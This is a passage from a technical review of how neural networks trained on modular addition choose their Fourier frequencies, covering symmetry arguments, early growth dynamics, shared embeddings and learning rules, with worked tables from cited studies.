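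### Embedding size and the course of training

A trainable embedding lets neurons influence one another. When one frequency becomes stronger in the embedding, every neuron receives more of it, and the neurons that use it strengthen it further. Ding and colleagues describe the result as competition between species for limited resources. Some frequencies die out early, while others settle into a stable circle.

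Their clearest evidence for limited resources is that, at a fixed modulus, the average number of surviving frequencies rose as they increased the embedding dimension from 16 to 128. At a fixed dimension, the average over 100 runs also rose with the modulus.

The norm argument predicts the second result but not the first. A frequency needs two dimensions for its circle, so 16 dimensions have room for eight circles at right angles to one another, more than the three to five that survive with 128 dimensions. Adding unused dimensions doesn't change the L2 norm or the margin of the best solution, so if training always found that solution, the number of frequencies should stay the same.

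The starting weights may explain this. A frequency's initial strength is a sum over the embedding dimensions, so with random Gaussian weights, adding dimensions makes it vary less between frequencies relative to its mean. The standard deviation is 25 percent of the mean with 16 dimensions and 9 percent with 128. When frequencies start with more similar strengths, more of them may survive the competition during training. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the number of frequencies depends partly on the starting weights.

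The learning rule may also matter, as *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) proposes. The paper compares a reference network with an "equalized" variant on addition modulo 31, keeping or removing frequencies in order of their strength in the first layer. Both networks rely on a small set of frequencies, but the variant spreads its dependence over more of them. If the learning rule causes this difference, an explanation based only on the architecture and the norm would not predict it, unless the rules favour different norms, as Adam and gradient descent do.

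The norm and the competition in the embedding could both contribute to the small number of frequencies, and most existing experiments change both at once. Adding an embedding raises the network's degree and also makes the neurons share weights. Training the squared one-hot network with an L2 penalty would test the norm separately, because its neurons share no weights. If the network drops most of its frequencies, the norm is enough to explain the small number, but if it keeps them all, competition within shared layers is the more likely cause.

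## Predict which frequencies a network will use

For a prime modulus, margin maximization cannot predict which frequencies a network will use. The task, the norm and the distribution of ordinary random starting weights are symmetric across all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, so each one appears equally often over many runs. The starting weights of a particular run, however, do carry information about which frequencies that network will use. The evidence addresses three questions: which frequency a single neuron takes, which frequencies survive in a network whose neurons share an embedding, and in what order frequencies appear.

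### Why no frequency has an advantage

For a prime p, multiplying every number in the task by the same r, from 1 to p − 1, relabels the numbers but preserves addition, so neurons of every frequency score equally. With p = 7 and r = 2, 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 3 + 1 = 4, which is also correct modulo 7.

Now relabel a network's weights in the same way, replacing u(a) with u(ra), and likewise for v and w. At p = 7, a cosine of frequency 1 changes as follows:

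| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2πa/7) | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| The same list, read at 2a | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The new list is a cosine of frequency 2. In general, frequency k becomes rk modulo p, where k and p − k count as the same wave. Doubling therefore turns frequency 1 into 2, frequency 2 into 3 (since 4 and 3 are the same wave), and frequency 3 into 1 (since 6 and 1 are the same wave). For any prime modulus and any two frequencies, some r turns the first into the second.

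Suppose two networks start with weights that differ only by such a relabelling, and both train on the full table. One-hot inputs have no built-in order, so the networks have the same loss and their gradients differ only by the relabelling. The relabelling only reorders the entries of each list, so it preserves the L2, L2,3 and L∞ norms and the spectral norm that Muon uses. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all treat every position in a list the same way, so the weights still differ only by the relabelling after any number of steps. If the first network at p = 7 ends up with frequencies 1 and 2, the second ends up with 2 and 3.

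When the starting weights are independent draws from a single distribution, both starting points are equally likely, and so are both outcomes. Every frequency therefore has the same chance of appearing. For networks that keep three to five of the 29 frequencies at p = 59, that chance is between 10 and 17 percent. An explanation that relies only on the task, the architecture and the norm cannot predict which frequencies a network will use more accurately than these odds allow.

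Other groups need not have this symmetry. When Jeong and colleagues trained networks on S5, the same 4-dimensional representation dominated in every run. No relabelling of S5 that preserves its multiplication turns that representation into the other 4-dimensional one, so one can have a consistent advantage. At a prime modulus, the same frequency dominating every run would suggest an error in the experiment or something that breaks the symmetry.

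The argument is weaker for sets of frequencies. At p = 31 there are 1,365 ways to choose four frequencies out of 15, and relabelling sorts them into 91 classes of 15 sets. Sets in the same class are equally likely, but different classes can have very different margins. With equal amplitudes, the smallest wrong-answer gap per frequency is 0.683 for frequencies 1, 4, 8 and 10, but 0.148 for 1, 2, 3 and 4. Doubling the first set gives 2, 8, 11 and 15, which has the same gap. Margin maximization could therefore predict how the surviving frequencies relate to one another, though it cannot predict any one of them. Comparing the gaps of surviving sets with those of random sets of the same size would test this.

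### Training subsets and composite moduli

Training on only a subset of the pairs breaks the symmetry. If the pair (5, 4) is in the training set at p = 7 but (3, 1) is not, doubling all the numbers mod 7 turns a training example into a test example. A particular subset can therefore favour some frequencies in every run that uses it. This advantage averages out if each run draws a new random subset, so experiments that reuse one split and experiments that redraw it can produce different results.

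A composite modulus n breaks the symmetry even on the full table. Multiplying by r relabels the numbers only if r and n have no common factor, and such an r never changes the greatest common divisor of k and n. The frequencies therefore fall into classes. For n = 15 there are three:

| Greatest common divisor with 15 | Frequencies | Answers that a single wave separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | All 15 |
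| 3 | 3, 6 | Only those that differ modulo 5 |
| 5 | 5 | Only those that differ modulo 3 |

Frequencies within a class are equally likely, but the symmetry argument does not establish this for frequencies in different classes. For an odd modulus and the L2,3 norm, the maximum-margin network gives every frequency the same share, regardless of class.

The classes matter when a network keeps only a few frequencies. Suppose a network for n = 15 used just two, with equal amplitudes. The best pairs are 1 with 4 and 2 with 7, which have a smallest gap of 0.60 per frequency. Any pair that contains frequency 5 has at most 0.35, and the pair 3 and 6 has zero, because neither wave separates answers that differ by 5. The margin therefore favours particular frequencies here, which it cannot do at a prime modulus. This prediction would not apply to one-hot networks with a single hidden layer, because the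 ones McCracken and colleagues trained used every frequency at moduli from 59 to 66, most of which are composite.

### Which frequency a neuron takes

At the start of training, a neuron's weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues worked out how each one grows while all the weights are still tiny. They analyze a squared network that trains on the full table with cross-entropy, and in which both inputs share one list of weights. Within a neuron, each frequency then has an input amplitude α, an output amplitude β and a phase mismatch D = 2φ − φ_w, where φ is the input phase. Under gradient flow, these change approximately as follows:

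- dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D
- dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D
- dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

(The main text has a minus sign in front of α²/β. The derivation in the appendix gives a plus, which also follows from the separate equations for the two phases.)

The first two equations show that both amplitudes grow when the mismatch is below 90 degrees and shrink when it is above. Each growth rate is a product of two amplitudes, so a frequency that is twice as large in both layers grows four times as fast. In the third equation, the phases always rotate towards alignment, and they rotate faster when the amplitudes are large. A badly misaligned frequency therefore shrinks at first, then grows once its mismatch falls below 90 degrees.

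The equations for each frequency in a neuron don't involve the other frequencies, so each grows as it would if the others were absent. The first frequency to start growing rapidly becomes the one the neuron uses.

He and colleagues prove which frequency dominates in a special case where every frequency starts with the same small amplitude κ in both layers and only the phases are random. It is the frequency with the smallest misalignment, meaning the shorter distance around the circle from D to zero. (The paper's main text defines misalignment as the larger of D and 2π − D, which would give a perfectly aligned frequency the worst possible value, but the proof uses the smaller.) With high probability, this frequency exceeds all the others by any chosen factor within a time of order log p/(pκ).

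The proof relies on the fact that if two frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the better-aligned one stays at least as well aligned and at least as large as the other. This is because better alignment speeds up growth, and larger amplitudes speed up alignment. The result holds only with high probability because it can fail when the two best frequencies start nearly tied or the initial phases are unusually bad.

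The paper's introduction claims a proof that a large starting amplitude and a small misalignment determine which frequency wins. The theorem covers only misalignment, because it assumes that all frequencies start with the same amplitude. The evidence for amplitude is a simulation that varied both quantities. After 10,000 steps, frequencies with larger starting amplitudes and smaller misalignments had grown more.

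Neither result determines the winner when one frequency is larger and another is better aligned. The growth equations do. In them, an amplitude becomes infinite after a finite time, which marks the point where the frequency takes off and the approximation for tiny weights fails. Solving the equations for equal starting amplitudes gives these times:

| Starting misalignment | Time to take-off, in units of 1/(pκ) | Relative to perfect alignment |
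|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.62 | 1 |
| 30 degrees | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 60 degrees | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| 90 degrees | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| 120 degrees | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| 150 degrees | 1.23 | 1.97 |

The time is inversely proportional to the starting amplitude. A frequency misaligned by 60 degrees therefore still beats a perfectly aligned one if it starts 10 percent larger in both layers. With ordinary Gaussian starting weights, the standard deviation of the amplitudes within a neuron is 52 percent of their mean, so amplitude should usually matter more than phase, except for frequencies that start badly misaligned.

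The table also shows that two frequencies that start with equal amplitudes can stay close in size through much of their growth. At p = 23, the best-aligned of a neuron's 11 frequencies is misaligned by 15 degrees on average, and the second best by 30. Two frequencies with these values start growing rapidly at times within 1.5 percent of each other, and the better-aligned one has to reach nearly 500 times its starting size before it is ten times as large as the other. The starting weights must be very small for the approximation to hold that long. With larger weights, a neuron could leave this early stage with two strong frequencies, and a later process such as weight decay would have to remove one.

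By symmetry, a neuron is equally likely to end up with any frequency. If each neuron's frequency is independent of the others, a wide network will have roughly the same number of neurons at each frequency, as one-hot networks with a single hidden layer do. The maximum-margin network also contains every frequency, but this explanation does not depend on the margin at the end of training. The explanation does not apply to networks that keep only a few frequencies.

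### Which frequencies survive in a shared embedding

Ding and colleagues tried to predict which frequencies survive training in networks with a trainable embedding, mostly at p = 59. They calculated each frequency's signal, the sum over all embedding dimensions of the squared size of its Fourier coefficient. They then trained many networks from the same starting embedding, each with new random weights in the later layers and a new choice of training pairs. A frequency's survival rate is the share of these runs in which it appeared in the final embedding.

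Over ten starting embeddings with 50 runs each, the correlation between a frequency's starting signal and its survival rate was 0.85. Starting signals in a random 128-dimensional embedding vary by only about 9 percent, so the frequencies that start with stronger signals have only a small initial advantage.

The losing frequencies are also present in the starting embedding. When the number of dimensions is at least p, a suitable projection of a random embedding contains a perfect circle for every frequency. To confirm that later layers can use such embeddings, Ding and colleagues froze random embeddings and trained only the later layers. The test loss dropped sharply once the dimension exceeded p.

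To test whether the signal causes survival or only correlates with it, they also changed the signals by hand. In one experiment, they enlarged or shrank a single frequency in a random embedding. The frequency survived in nearly every run when its signal was far above the average of the others, and rarely when it was far below. Because they changed nothing else, this is the best evidence that the starting embedding influences which frequencies survive.

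In another experiment, Ding and colleagues built embeddings with only two substantial frequencies and set the signals of all the others to one millionth. The stronger of the two always survived. The weaker one survived more often when its signal was closer to the stronger one's, but sometimes the network dropped it and revived one of the suppressed frequencies instead. They do not explain why this happens.

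One possible reason, which they did not test, is that a network might gain from reviving a third frequency when its first two have a small combined wrong-answer gap. At p = 59, the best pair of frequencies reaches a smallest gap of 0.34 at amplitude 1, but frequencies 1 and 2 reach only 0.03. If so, revivals should be more common when the two starting frequencies have a small combined gap.

The second predictor is how fast a signal changes at the start. Ding and colleagues call this the gradient and measure it over the first four training steps. All the signals shrink at first because of the strong weight decay, but those that shrink least are more likely to survive. Unlike the starting signal, the gradient also reflects the later layers and the training pairs. This may be why the two together predict which signals survive better than either does alone. The gradient is less of a forecast,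 though, because it can only be measured after training begins.

The prediction is much weaker for individual runs. The correlation of 0.85 comes from averages over 50 runs, and averaging removes most of the influence of the other weights and the training pairs. A linear classifier that used the signal and the gradient correctly labelled 83.8 percent of frequencies as survivors or losers. But when three to five of 29 frequencies survive, labelling every frequency a loser is correct 83 to 90 percent of the time, so the classifier did no better than this unless the researchers balanced the two groups.

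They also modelled how the frequencies affect one another. A system of linear equations, in which each signal's rate of change depends on all the signals, closely reproduced the training curves, and a version with very few nonzero interactions did nearly as well. In the fitted equations, some frequencies help each other and others compete. The researchers fitted the equations to curves from completed runs, so the good fit shows that the interactions are simple but doesn't show that they can be predicted before training.

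### In what order frequencies appear

With very small starting weights, a network can learn its frequencies one after another. Kunin and colleagues describe this training as alternating between two steps. During a plateau in the loss, neurons with weights still close to zero turn towards useful directions without affecting the output. Then one of them grows large enough to affect it, the loss drops, and the active neurons adjust to one another before the next plateau.

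The order in which the network learns frequencies depends on each neuron's utility, which measures how well its output matches the part of the target that the active neurons do not yet produce. For a neuron with a squared activation, the norm grows at a rate proportional to the utility times the square of the norm, while the direction changes at a rate proportional to the norm itself. While the norm is tiny, the direction therefore settles long before the norm grows. The time the neuron then takes to activate is inversely proportional to its utility, so the neurons with the highest utility activate first. Once they have learned a frequency, it disappears from the remaining error, and the network learns the next one.

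With one-hot inputs, the best neuron at each frequency has the same utility, so the order in which a network learns the frequencies depends on its starting weights. Kunin and colleagues break this tie with an input encoding whose Fourier coefficients differ in size. They conclude that networks then learn the frequencies in order, from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

An encoding has this effect because it rescales the frequencies in a neuron's input weights. Suppose each number a is represented by a template, which is a list of p numbers, shifted a places. One-hot encoding uses a template with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A neuron's response to a is the dot product of its input weights with the shifted template, which multiplies each frequency in the weights by the template's Fourier coefficient at that frequency. The useful part of a squared neuron's output contains the product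 of its responses to the two inputs. If the outputs stay one-hot, the template therefore multiplies the contribution of a frequency-k neuron by the square of the template's coefficient at k.

For example, suppose that at p = 7 each number is encoded with a 1 at its own position and ½ at each of the two neighbouring positions. The coefficients at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are then 1.62, 0.78 and 0.10. Neurons of these frequencies contribute 2.64, 0.60 and 0.01 times as much, respectively, as they do with one-hot inputs. Frequency 1 should therefore appear first and frequency 3 last.

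This encoding also changes the maximum-margin network, as the certificate method shows. Put all the weight on the two wrong answers that are off by 1, instead of weighting all six equally. A neuron's score is then proportional to the template's factor times the lead that one cosine has over those two answers:

| Frequency | Factor from the template | Lead over answers off by 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
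| 1 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.02 |

Frequency 1 has the highest product, so the best neurons all use it. Eight of them add up to a pure cosine. With this cosine, the two weighted answers tie for the highest score among the wrong answers on every pair. This completes the certificate, so with this template, every network with the largest L2,3 margin on the full table uses only frequency 1.

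Margin maximization can therefore predict individual frequencies once the encoding breaks the symmetry. A network trained on squared error with targets of 0 and 1 would learn frequency 1 first but need all three frequencies to fit the table exactly, whereas a network with the largest margin would need only frequency 1. The first frequency to appear is therefore not enough to predict which ones a network will have at the end.

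### Whether the learning rule matters

*Grokking Can Be Steered* compares learning rules on addition modulo 31, using ReLU networks with one-hot inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It counts how many of the 15 frequencies, starting with the strongest, are needed to recover 95 percent of a network's test accuracy. The average was 6.7 for networks trained by backpropagation with Adam and 9.3 for networks trained by deep feedback control. In deep feedback control, a controller pushes the network's output towards the target, and each layer learns from the difference between its activity with and without the controller.

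The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the learning rule. The controller's error signal comes from squared error, which by itself requires more frequencies than the cross-entropy used in the backpropagation runs. The networks trained with the controller also had about half the weight norm of those trained with backpropagation, and a tenth of their average lead.

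A second comparison is better matched because it changes only the size of the gradients in the first hidden layer and keeps backpropagation, Adam, the loss, the data and the starting weights the same. At every step, the researchers rescale the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the average size for that layer, without changing its direction. They call this credit equalization. The table shows the average test accuracy over five runs when only the strongest frequencies remain.

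| Frequencies kept | Ordinary backpropagation | With credit equalization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The equalized networks need about two more frequencies to reach the same accuracy. The ranking is meaningful for both kinds of network, because keeping eight random frequencies gives an accuracy of only 0.58 for ordinary networks and 0.64 for equalized ones. Individual neurons also become more selective, as the average share of a neuron's input power at its strongest frequency rises from 67 to 88 percent.

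Weight decay is part of the explanation. These runs apply Adam to the sum of the gradient and the decay term, so a neuron with a small gradient mostly just shrinks. In the ordinary networks, 84 of the 256 first-layer neurons end up nearly unused, while in the equalized networks none do. Rescaling each neuron's weight decay instead of its gradient also keeps all the neurons in use. Changing the learning rule therefore acts much like changing the penalty on the weights, which is where one would look for a cause under the margin account. Losing neurons at random would not remove frequencies, though, because the remaining 150 or so would almost certainly still cover all 15.

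These comparisons count frequencies without identifying them. Credit equalization, like Adam, treats all positions in a weight list alike, so by the symmetry argument it cannot favour any particular frequency when results are averaged over starting weights and training subsets. The measured agreement between networks is consistent with this. Among networks that shared one training subset but had different starting weights, the logits of two ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.446. Between networks trained with different rules, the correlations ranged from 0.427 to 0.467. If each rule had its own preferred frequencies, networks trained with the same rule should agree more than networks trained with different rules. This test is weak because the logits of all accurate networks peak at the correct answer.

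The learning rule could still change which frequencies a network ends up using in a single run. Even if two frequencies start out nearly tied, rescaling the gradients may affect their signals or phases differently. Testing this would require training networks with different rules from the same starting weights and on the same pairs, then comparing their strongest frequencies one by one.
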